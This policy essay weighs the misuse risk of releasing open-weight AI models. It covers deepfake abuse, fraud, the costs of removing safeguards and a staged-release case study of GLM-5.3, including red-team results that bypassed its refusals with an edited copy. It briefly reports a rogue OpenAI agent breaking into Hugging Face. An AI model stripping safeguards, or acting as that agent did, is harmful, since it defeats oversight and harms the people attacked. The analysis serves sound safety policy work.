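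Working out where someone took a photograph is similar, because a street sign, a shopfront and a line of hills may together reveal a location that none of them would reveal alone. For fraud, image input mostly saves typing, since a criminal can copy out the words on an invoice. It could matter more in a dangerous physical task, where a novice may be unable to describe an equipment fault but can photograph it. A fair test of how much images help would give two groups the same task and the same VLM with its safeguards removed, and let only one group send pictures.

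Generators are very different. Abuse through fake sexual imagery often depends on a photograph of the victim, and the 4chan study documents thousands of examples.

### What would have happened without the release?

Evidence that someone used an open model to do harm is not enough to blame its release, because the person might have done the same with something else. Marginal risk is the difference between two quantities:

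marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Nobody can observe the second quantity directly, so estimates of it depend on a baseline. The baseline should include older tools, closed services, other open models and existing defences against the harm.

One example among generators is Stable Diffusion, first released publicly in August 2022. Kamachee and colleagues describe the older alternatives as slow, demanding or unconvincing. DALL-E 2, a closed model, had made a similar leap in quality four months earlier. OpenAI had filtered its training data, checked requests and images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people.

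Two other cases make it harder to conclude that open weights made the difference. Stable Diffusion 2 was open but was little used for sexual content. Cui and colleagues report that in the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's Grok, a closed model, to make an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

| | Weak safeguards against sexual images | Stronger safeguards against sexual images |
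|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Grok: an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | DALL-E 2: no known large-scale abuse of this kind |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 1: 37,075 sexual versions | Stable Diffusion 2: 186 sexual versions |

The numbers in the table measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. The Grok estimate is also rough. Its implied average of more than 11,000 images an hour is higher than the peak of 7,751 in another count that Kamachee and colleagues cite. The pattern still suggests that weak safeguards matter at least as much as open weights. Open weights make it harder to correct the mistake of releasing a model with weak safeguards, since Stability AI could not recall the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.

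The marginal risk of the first Stable Diffusion release was therefore probably high. A similar image generator released today would add much less risk, because so many already exist. A model that does something new can raise the risk again. The IWF's count of abuse videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in the year when capable open video generators spread, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused the increase.

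Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that safeguards on new models are pointless once an unsafe one is available. They say small obstacles still deter casual offenders, many of whom are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. The analogy is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. But the argument still holds if enough of those who act on impulse give up, even if others persist.

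A fraudster could use a VLM stripped of its safeguards to read a stolen invoice and write a convincing demand for payment. An ordinary VLM would probably help too, since reading an invoice and drafting a payment reminder are everyday office tasks. The fraudster could also type the details into a stripped text-only model. For a single invoice, then, removing the VLM's safeguards adds very little. For thousands of scanned documents, automatic reading would save a lot of work, but the official model can do that too. The marginal risk would be higher for a request that ordinary models refuse and that depends on the picture, such as naming a stranger in a photograph. Even then, the baseline would have to include face-search websites.

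### Does a thin record mean little harm?

There is a reasonable case that language models stripped of their safeguards, including VLMs, have done little serious damage so far. People have downloaded them tens of millions of times, and removing safeguards has been cheap since at least 2023. If the models were causing large-scale harm, some cases should have come to light by now through arrests, leaked chats or boasting. NPR's examples are a claim, a forum tip and some pornography. The developer of a widely used removal tool told NPR that a model is just a way of finding and processing information, like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool.

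The usual reply is that a model run on someone's own computer leaves few traces. Investigators may learn about a conversation only if they seize the computer and the user has kept the files. A fraud victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message, let alone which model.

How much the silence tells us depends on how often such cases would come to light. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators could link one serious incident in 20 to a stripped model. If there had been 20 incidents, the chance that they linked none of them would be

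0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

At the assumed rate of linking incidents to open models, the chance of having no confirmed cases after 100 incidents would be below 1%. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be compatible with a few dozen serious incidents but not with several hundred. If investigators could link only one incident in 1,000, even several hundred could easily produce no confirmed cases.

Harm from models run locally can still come to light. People also run image generators on their own machines, yet the abuse was discovered because the pictures spread and victims recognised themselves. Local use can hide which model someone used, but it cannot hide a bombing or a large fraud, so it better explains the lack of links to a model than the lack of known victims. The explanation is strongest for harms that are hard to detect anyway, such as a stalker finding out where someone lives.

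The record also covers mostly weaker models. Automated tools for removing safeguards spread only in late 2025, and recent open models are far more capable than those of 2023. A few years with little recorded harm offer some reassurance about common crimes, which would have had many chances to appear. They offer much less about rare and very serious ones, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because we would expect few of those even if the risk had grown.

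## How should effort be divided between inference-time and training-time safety?

The right division depends on who the safeguards have to stop. Filters on hosted services can prevent a lot of casual misuse, but they barely affect people who are willing to run their own copy of a model. Leaving a dangerous capability out of the weights works against both groups, although developers can do that for only some kinds of harm.

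### How much harm remains

A simple formula puts both kinds of effort on the same scale. Let g be the share of harmful attempts that people make through guarded services, meaning hosted services with working filters. Let d be the share of those attempts that the filters block, and s the share of blocked attempts that later succeed through a stripped copy. The last input, t, is the share of harm that never happens because every copy of the model lacks the necessary capability. Compared with a world without any of these safeguards, the harm that remains is

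(1 − g·d·(1 − s))·(1 − t).

The product g·d·(1 − s) is the share of attempts that filters stop for good.

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the values below are only illustrations. In the casual case, people mostly use guarded services and seldom look for an unguarded copy of the model after a refusal. In the determined case, most people start with an unguarded copy, and a blocked attempt usually succeeds elsewhere.

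| Kind of misuse | g | d | s | Harm remaining if t = 0 | Harm remaining if t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| Determined | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 99.2% | 69.4% |

The filters are equally accurate in both cases, but they prevent half the harm from casual misuse and less than 1% of the harm from determined misuse. The next table shows the effect of improving one input at a time by 0.1, starting from t = 0.

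| Improvement | Casual misuse: harm remaining | Determined misuse: harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 99.2% |
| More attempts go through guarded services (g) | 42.4% | 98.4% |
| Filters block more attempts (d) | 43.3% | 99.1% |
| Fewer blocked attempts succeed elsewhere (s) | 44.0% | 98.4% |
| Missing capabilities prevent more harm (t) | 44.6% | 89.3% |

All four improvements help about equally against casual misuse, but only the last makes much difference against determined misuse, where even a perfect filter would leave 99% of the harm. Easy access to stripped copies also makes filters less effective against casual users. If half of these users' blocked attempts succeeded elsewhere, 72% of the harm would remain instead of 49.6%.

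Most harms involve both casual and determined people. With these numbers, improving the filters by 0.1 prevents more harm than raising t by 0.1 only if casual misuse causes at least 88% of the total. But the two improvements are unlikely to take the same effort. A company can replace a guard model in a few weeks, whereas raising t may require a developer to train a new model.

### Where the formula could mislead

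The most important assumption is independence. Multiplying by (1 − t) is correct only if missing capabilities prevent the same share of harm among the attempts that filters stop as among those that get through. In the casual case with t = 0.3, 34.7% of the harm then remains. If the missing capabilities prevented only harm that the filters would have stopped anyway, 49.6% would remain. If they prevented only harm that the filters would have missed, 19.6% would remain. Overlap hardly matters in the determined case because the filters stop so little, and the result stays between 69.2% and 70.0%.

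Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed under the same conditions. Dung and Mai are writing about making highly capable AI safe, but the arithmetic also applies to VLMs. A guard model and refusal training that both relied mainly on typed examples could both miss an instruction printed in a photograph.

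The inputs can also affect each other. A stricter filter might raise d from 0.8 to 0.9 but lead some casual users to start with a stripped copy. If g fell from 0.7 to 0.6 as a result, the remaining harm would rise from 49.6% to 51.4%.

The formula gives every attempt the same weight, so a biological attack counts no more than an abusive message. It also uses the same t for everyone, although t would fall to zero for anyone who downloaded a version with the missing capability restored.

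### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Whether a safeguard belongs to training or inference matters less than how much it costs the person running the model to remove it.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Cost of removing it from a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter supplied with the weights | Inference | Almost nothing |
| Refusal training | Training | An hour or two on one rented chip for a moderate-sized model, or nothing if a stripped copy is online |
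| Unlearning | Training | Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples |
| Filtering of training data | Training | Many hours of computing, plus suitable training text, which may cost much more |
| Some layers kept on the developer's server | Inference | Rebuilding the missing layers, which is easy for small models but untested for large ones |

The last row describes a partial release, because users cannot run the whole model themselves. Casper and colleagues discuss this approach as a possible step before full publication. It acts during inference but could be harder to remove than refusal training. Its drawback is delay, because the user's computer and the server have to exchange data for every token.

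Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a way to turn removal costs into risk estimates. Suppose a novice needs r answers and could get Q of them a day from an assistant without safeguards. The project takes r/Q days. Safeguards lengthen it to

r/Q + E(r) days,

where E(r) is the time spent getting around them. The developer then estimates how many people would persist that long.

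Suppose someone needs 60 answers from a model and can get four a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 15 days. If a hosted service's filters and account bans add half a day per answer, it takes 45 days. If the weights are public, the same person can spend one day removing the safeguards from a private copy and finish in 16 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why public weights change the calculation, because the delay from safeguards no longer grows with the number of answers someone wants.

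Clymer and colleagues designed their method for hosted assistants. Part of their argument is that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, which is untrue once the weights are public. They define a novice partly as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, but removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs only about $1,200.

A safeguard that is cheap to remove can still be worth having. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares open-weight releases with default safeguards to releases with minimal restrictions, assuming that skilled adversaries can strip the defaults. Two of the terms in this comparison nearly cancel at Commey's starting values. Without them, the safeguards are worthwhile if

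δm > fv.

Here m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. Defenders prevent an amount of harm v by using the model, but lose a share f of this benefit because the safeguards hinder them. Commey sets δ at 0.62 and f at 0.13. With these values, the safeguards reduce net harm unless defenders prevent nearly five times as much harm as opportunistic users cause.

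Commey chose those values as illustrations. In a fuller comparison of four release policies, minimal restrictions came out best in 6.8% of 2,048 combinations of inputs. That share fell to 0.5% with narrower input ranges and rose to 10.6% with wider ones. The percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities.

### What safeguards cost honest users

Over-refusal is the main drawback of filters. Suppose ten of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a stricter threshold blocks one more of the ten but also 300 more harmless requests. In the casual case, users give up after nine tenths of blocked attempts, so the operator refuses about 330 harmless requests for each harmful attempt it prevents. In the determined case, they give up after only a tenth, and the figure rises to 3,000. Strict filtering makes most sense where blocked users are likely to give up.

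Removing knowledge from the weights has a different drawback, because people who need that knowledge for good reasons lose it too. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this the "Use-Misuse Tradeoff" in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Reducing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it might also hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

A company can relax an inference-time filter for verified researchers. If it filtered the training data instead, the model never learned the material, but the company can supply it by putting a scientific paper in the prompt. This worked well with the filtered text models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering training data is also risky for the developer. Casper and colleagues note that errors may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and correcting them could mean training the model again from scratch.

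Bengio and colleagues add that limiting some capabilities conflicts with commercial aims. Programming skill is useful for cyberattacks, but few developers would remove it because it is also very valuable to honest customers.

### Three views of where to invest

Some researchers want to put durable safeguards first. Casper and colleagues leave output filters out of their research agenda for open-weight models, partly because users can easily disable them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that controlling what models can do should be a separate goal from alignment, which depends more on context and people's preferences. They want firm limits that hold even when someone tries to get around them.

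The determined case supports this view because nothing else in the formula prevents much harm there. But few durable safeguards exist. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) urged developers to invest in tamper-resistant training and unlearning, but warned that both were at an early stage. Later results in *TamperBench* were discouraging. Durability is therefore a good reason to fund research and to filter data in a few specialised fields, but it is too early to rely on it more widely.

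Others would start with safety measures where people use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that the harmful part of a phishing email is the attachment or the linked page, which the model that wrote the email may never see. The email itself is ordinary, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

A company that deploys a model knows more about how it will be used than its developer does. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this with traditional safety engineering, which would assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. An invoice-reading assistant has a similarly narrow job, so its operator can block requests that would be normal for a general chatbot.

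This view offers little protection against someone who runs a private copy of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept an exception for child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce because it is harmful in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

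The third view is that society should prepare for misuse that no one can prevent. Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that sophisticated users can already get capable open models, so policy has to concentrate on the consequences. Bernardi and colleagues divide such preparations into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a company could prepare for targeted phishing by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise suspicious messages and putting misleading documents on its servers to reduce the value of anything stolen.

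Clymer and colleagues show how to include these measures in a risk calculation, as reductions in either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. If the measures reduced harm by 30% in the determined case, 69.4% would remain, the same as with t = 0.3. Nobody can undo that protection by editing a model's weights, and much of it also works against attackers who don't use AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences of this kind place a great burden on the rest of society. They also take time to build. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes using "adaptation buffers", which Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. This time may be short,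 since the best open models are only months behind closed ones.

Trying to stop the spread of model weights altogether would have its own drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors could at least concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas weights are easy to copy.

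### Who should put effort where

Only the developer of an open-weight model can keep a capability out of every official copy, and it has to do so before release. Where the danger depends on specialised knowledge, it should filter the training data and check the result by attacking the model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. A VLM's developer should run these tests with images as well as text. Refusal training is still worthwhile because it deters casual users and causes honest deployers little trouble.

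For a company deploying the model, t is already fixed. The company should choose a suitable model, check that its own fine-tuning hasn't weakened refusals, and spend nearly all its remaining effort at the point of use. Rescorla recommends treating the model inside an AI agent as if it were malicious and limiting what the agent can do. If an assistant can read invoices but cannot send payments, a hidden instruction in an invoice cannot make it transfer money. Unlike a guard model, this restriction doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

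Hosting providers can influence many products at once, so if they filter by default, more attempts will meet a filter, which raises g. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, whether its weights are open or closed. An account's history may contain hundreds of requests, which gives an investigator much more evidence than a filter gets from one. Platforms that distribute model files can't monitor private use, but they can make stripped copies harder to find, which would lower s and protect the value of other companies' filters.

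A public research funder should favour work that no company has a strong reason to pay for. Companies already want better guard models for their own products. They have less reason to attack other developers' published defences, strengthen hospitals and water systems, or test whether filtered VLMs stay safe after fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues also want security tools for AI to remain affordable for critical public infrastructure.

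Dung and Mai suggest prioritising techniques that fail in different conditions from existing ones, even if they are less reliable on their own. Suppose a guard misses 20% of attacks. If a new safeguard misses 10%, and the guard also misses all of those, 10% get through both. A safeguard that misses 40% independently of the guard would let only 8% through.

Funders can also influence where specialists work. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues against concentrating safety talent in the companies that build AI models, because cybersecurity specialists work throughout the economy. The argument is especially relevant to open-weight models, which many companies besides their developers deploy.

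### How priorities change with the harm

The most useful place to intervene depends on the harm. The table compares the options for each harm, and covers image generators where they are the main source.

| Harm | Leaving the capability out of the weights | Guarding hosted services | Defences outside the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraud | Hardly possible, because the messages look ordinary | Some use, mainly through account monitoring | Email scanners and lists of malicious sites |
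| Cyberattacks | Limited, because attackers and defenders need the same skills | Useful against casual attackers | Finding and fixing software flaws sooner |
| Biological weapons | Promising, but tested mainly on text models | Useful, though false alarms could hinder research | Controls on materials and screening of DNA orders |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Possible in image generators, but fine-tuning can restore it | Very useful for public image-editing tools | Action against the sites and their payment services |
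| Naming a stranger in a photograph with a VLM | Hard to separate from ordinary image recognition | Useful, because a guard can inspect the photograph | Few that would act before the harm |

The case for durable safeguards is strongest for biological weapons, because the harm could be enormous and some of the necessary knowledge is rare. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical even here. They argue that the hardest steps are practical ones, such as obtaining materials and growing cultures, and that most of the questions involved concern ordinary biology. A model that could never help someone make a biological weapon would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Rescorla likewise expects the main defences to be physical, such as restricting dangerous ingredients and detecting attempts to buy them.

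Over-refusal is easier to accept for sexual images. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated images made without consent as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves, because a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. The only reliable policy is to refuse all nudity. Many developers accept that loss, but hardly any would accept a model that refused to write emails.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little cyberattack risk by automating the search for software flaws. By July 2026, Rescorla described AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting such flaws, and thought the situation favoured attackers. Developers can remove little of this ability from models, so faster software repair deserves a larger share of safety effort than it did in 2024.

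## What should developers, hosting platforms and governments do about release?

A developer cannot take back published weights, so most of the useful safety work has to happen before release. The developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, allow for later improvements, and delay release long enough for defenders to prepare. Hosting platforms can do the most about tools made for abuse and the models they run themselves. Governments have written most of their AI laws for the original developer, and few of those laws cover people who remove a model's safeguards.

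### From hosted access to published weights

Developers can choose from several arrangements between keeping a model closed and publishing it on the first day.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Answers through a website or programming interface | Filter requests, ban users, correct or withdraw the model |
| Vetted access | The hosted model, for approved organisations only | All of the above, and choose the users |
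| Staged release | Hosted or vetted access first, the weights later | All of the above until publication, then very little |
| Gated download | The weights, after giving a name or accepting terms | Turn some applicants away, but not control their copies |
| Full release at once | The weights | Publish a corrected version and warn people |

Anthropic has given Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can build cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI skipped limited release and made the weights of its text-only gpt-oss models public, after testing how harmful an attacker could make them.

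In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before it publishes the weights. But the stages are worth little unless the developer is prepared to stop at one of them. If it announces a publication date before it has finished its tests, acting on a bad result will be awkward.

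### What a release test should measure

Developers should base the decision to release a VLM's weights on what the model can do after they have removed its refusals themselves, and their tests should include tasks with images. It is useful to know that the official model refuses, say, 99% of dangerous requests, but someone will probably publish a version without the refusals within days, and the people most likely to cause harm will use that version.

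A test on release day also cannot capture what other people will later add to the model. A cautious developer would publish only if

S + m < T.

Here S is the model's score on a test of dangerous ability with its safeguards removed, T is the score at which the developer would consider publication too risky, and m is a margin for later improvement.

Two text-only models from the Chinese company Z.ai give an idea of how large m may need to be. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, the training that follows the long initial run. Z.ai adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

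| Test in Z.ai's model card | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

If Z.ai had set its limit at 50 on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed easily, but a model with the same base would have failed two months later. Z.ai would have needed a margin of 30 points to anticipate that. Because Z.ai knows its own model and has a lot of computing power, 30 points is a better guide to what another well-funded laboratory could add than to what a criminal could. But some gains need no training. GLM-5.3 solved 24% more of the ExploitGym tasks when it had six hours instead of two, so a test with a short time limit will make a model look safer than it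 is.

Outside testers can also assess a model before its weights are published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), came out in July, four days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which accepts images. It was right to publish the assessment first, but four days would have left little time to act on an alarming result.

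### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 is the best-documented attempt at a staged release of a powerful open-weight model. GLM-5.3 accepts and produces only text, according to CometAPI's *Tekniske spesifikasjoner for GLM-5.3*. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, is multimodal and also has public weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Most of the evidence below concerns the larger, text-only model.

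On 14 August, Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would also reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

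Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights. The other two, like the programme for verified users, apply only to Z.ai's own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged at the time that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

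Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, and modified versions were online within days, as Vonk reports. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic was more alarmed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published twelve days later. It wrote that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could, and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk sets out both groups' figures.

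| Test and tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks only (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of open-source programs (Anthropic) | 4% of tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit (CAISI) | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| ExploitGym (CAISI) | 9.4% | Best American model: 44.4% |

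CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted how many attempts produced a complete attack. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models it had tested. GLM-5.3 could nearly match the April model and still be well behind the models CAISI used. The gap between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance.

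A third group, the security firm Irregular, ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the model failed the other ten on every attempt.

Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards in simulations and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the approach, while the same approaches failed against the safeguarded Claude models. They reached 100% with a copy whose weights Anthropic had edited. Making that copy took about 2,200 GPU hours and $4,400, though an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions than the original.

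As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but CAISI's results support the main one, that GLM-5.3 was a significant step for open models. The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" fairly describes what a determined person faces, but it leaves out that Z.ai trained the model to refuse, and that the refusals worked on people who asked outright. Z.ai could not have made the refusals hard to remove in the two weeks, because nobody yet knows how to do that for a model of this size.

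### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered on 6 October in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He argued that people who warned about open models had in effect made a testable prediction that publishing a model equivalent to Mythos would cause serious, visible harm. GLM-5.3 was such a model, he said, and little seemed to have changed although its weights had been public for more than a month. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) likewise reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by that date.

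Lambert went further and said that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. However, in April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had already treated an open model with Mythos-level skills as a more serious concern than the more hypothetical dangers behind earlier alarms, such as biological weapons.

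A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, along with more reported hacks, in what people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and to not being an expert on cybersecurity. Lambert concedes that "fine" should have been defined as an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, with public infrastructure still working. Lambert also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

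Part of the case is that an attack takes several steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert argues that an attacker would still have to get the right people to visit the page, avoid detection and do something profitable with the files. Meanwhile, defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaw.

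This is a good argument against the most dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the model had leaked in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the organisations in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 therefore faced software that defenders had been examining for months. A leak in April would have given attackers and defenders the tool on the same day. The caution that Lambert thinks was exaggerated may be partly why September was calm.

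A month is also a short test, because criminals need time to build a new model into their work and victims may take weeks to notice a break-in. Even then, investigators can rarely tell which model helped. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the biggest change for criminals is privacy, because open weights let them run teams of hacking agents without a provider logging the work. If Saxe is right, the effect would be a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which Lambert also expects. They disagree mainly about how much society should worry about it.

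Black October does not settle the matter for either side, because defenders doing their job can produce a burst of disclosures, and none of the incidents Lambert discusses has been publicly linked to GLM-5.3.

### What delay can buy

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI estimates this lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one, then counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

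CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) separately reached a similar answer. It found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the much larger jump Mythos Preview made in April. On Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in a little over four months.

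A lag of four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days, so Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the preparation time by 7% to 12%. A three-month delay would have lengthened it by 43% to 75%. Both estimates hold only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. That was a reasonable assumption for a short period in August, because Axios reports that only two closed models beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's comparison. When several open models are equally capable, one developer's delay adds almost no preparation time, and its partners and customers may move to a rival.

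The delay before release also has to be used to fix software flaws. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high severity. If maintainers can fix such flaws and users can install the fixes before the weights are published, the delay prevents attacks. Two weeks is short for that, so it would make more sense to tie publication to progress on the fixes than to a date.

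Delaying release helps less when there is no vulnerability to patch, as with fake nudes. The extra time could go into detection tools and help for victims, but a developer of an image generator would gain more from fixing the model before release.

### The case for openness

The case for publishing weights goes beyond lower prices and privacy. Safeguards on closed models also fail, and when they are too strict, they often hurt defenders. In July, a rogue OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. When the company tried to investigate, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, Axios reports. The company was under attack and could not wait for a provider to change its filter settings, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

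Z.ai makes a related argument about who gets to defend themselves. Vetted programmes tend to admit large organisations, while much of the world's software depends on volunteers and small security teams who aren't invited. An attacker needs only one neglected program, and such programs will stay neglected if only a few dozen partners have the best tools for finding flaws.

Closed models don't reliably keep criminals out either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker with modest skills who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged one violation of its usage policy and the other flagged nine. The hacker claimed to have permission for the work, and a model can't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester using only the conversation. Uren concludes that trying to keep such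 models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest reason for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. A government that can put pressure on those companies shares that control. Outsiders cannot check a closed model's workings for bias or hidden behaviour, and a country or business that depends on one has no recourse if the provider withdraws it. Public weights limit all of these powers. They also allow research that no provider has to approve, including the safety research on DeepSeek R1 that Casper and colleagues mention.

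The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that centralised responses such as export controls and gated releases may not improve security. They could strengthen a few firms and agencies while drawing money and attention away from fixing the weak infrastructure that makes attacks so damaging.

These are good reasons to want capable open models, and they weigh heavily against keeping a whole class of models permanently closed. They are much weaker reasons to publish a particular model today instead of in three months. A company using an open model a few months behind the frontier still has a tool that nobody can take away, and researchers can still examine it. Openness also spreads power less evenly than the argument suggests. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, so most people will still use it on someone else's server,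 although they can choose the provider.

Both sides of the debate have commercial interests, though these don't make either side's argument wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei urges caution, and his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models.

The fairest way to release a very capable model would probably be to start with vetted access that is broad, quick and open to small teams in any country, then publish the weights once the model without its safeguards falls below the agreed limit or equivalent models are already public. The hard part is deciding who runs the vetting, because leaving it to the developer alone would deny critics of concentrated power most of what they asked for.

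### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face's content policy, which makes consent a central principle, prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts and any sexual content involving minors. Thousands of language models whose refusals have been removed remain on the platform, so Hugging Face evidently does not consider a lack of refusals a violation in itself.

Hugging Face has reportedly enforced its policy unevenly, even where the policy is clear. 404 Media found models of real people on the platform, and Transformer found tools for digitally undressing politicians. Both seem to conflict with a rule based on consent. In October, Hugging Face removed one cyberattack model but not its developer's others, which suggests that the platform responds to complaints rather than searching for violations.

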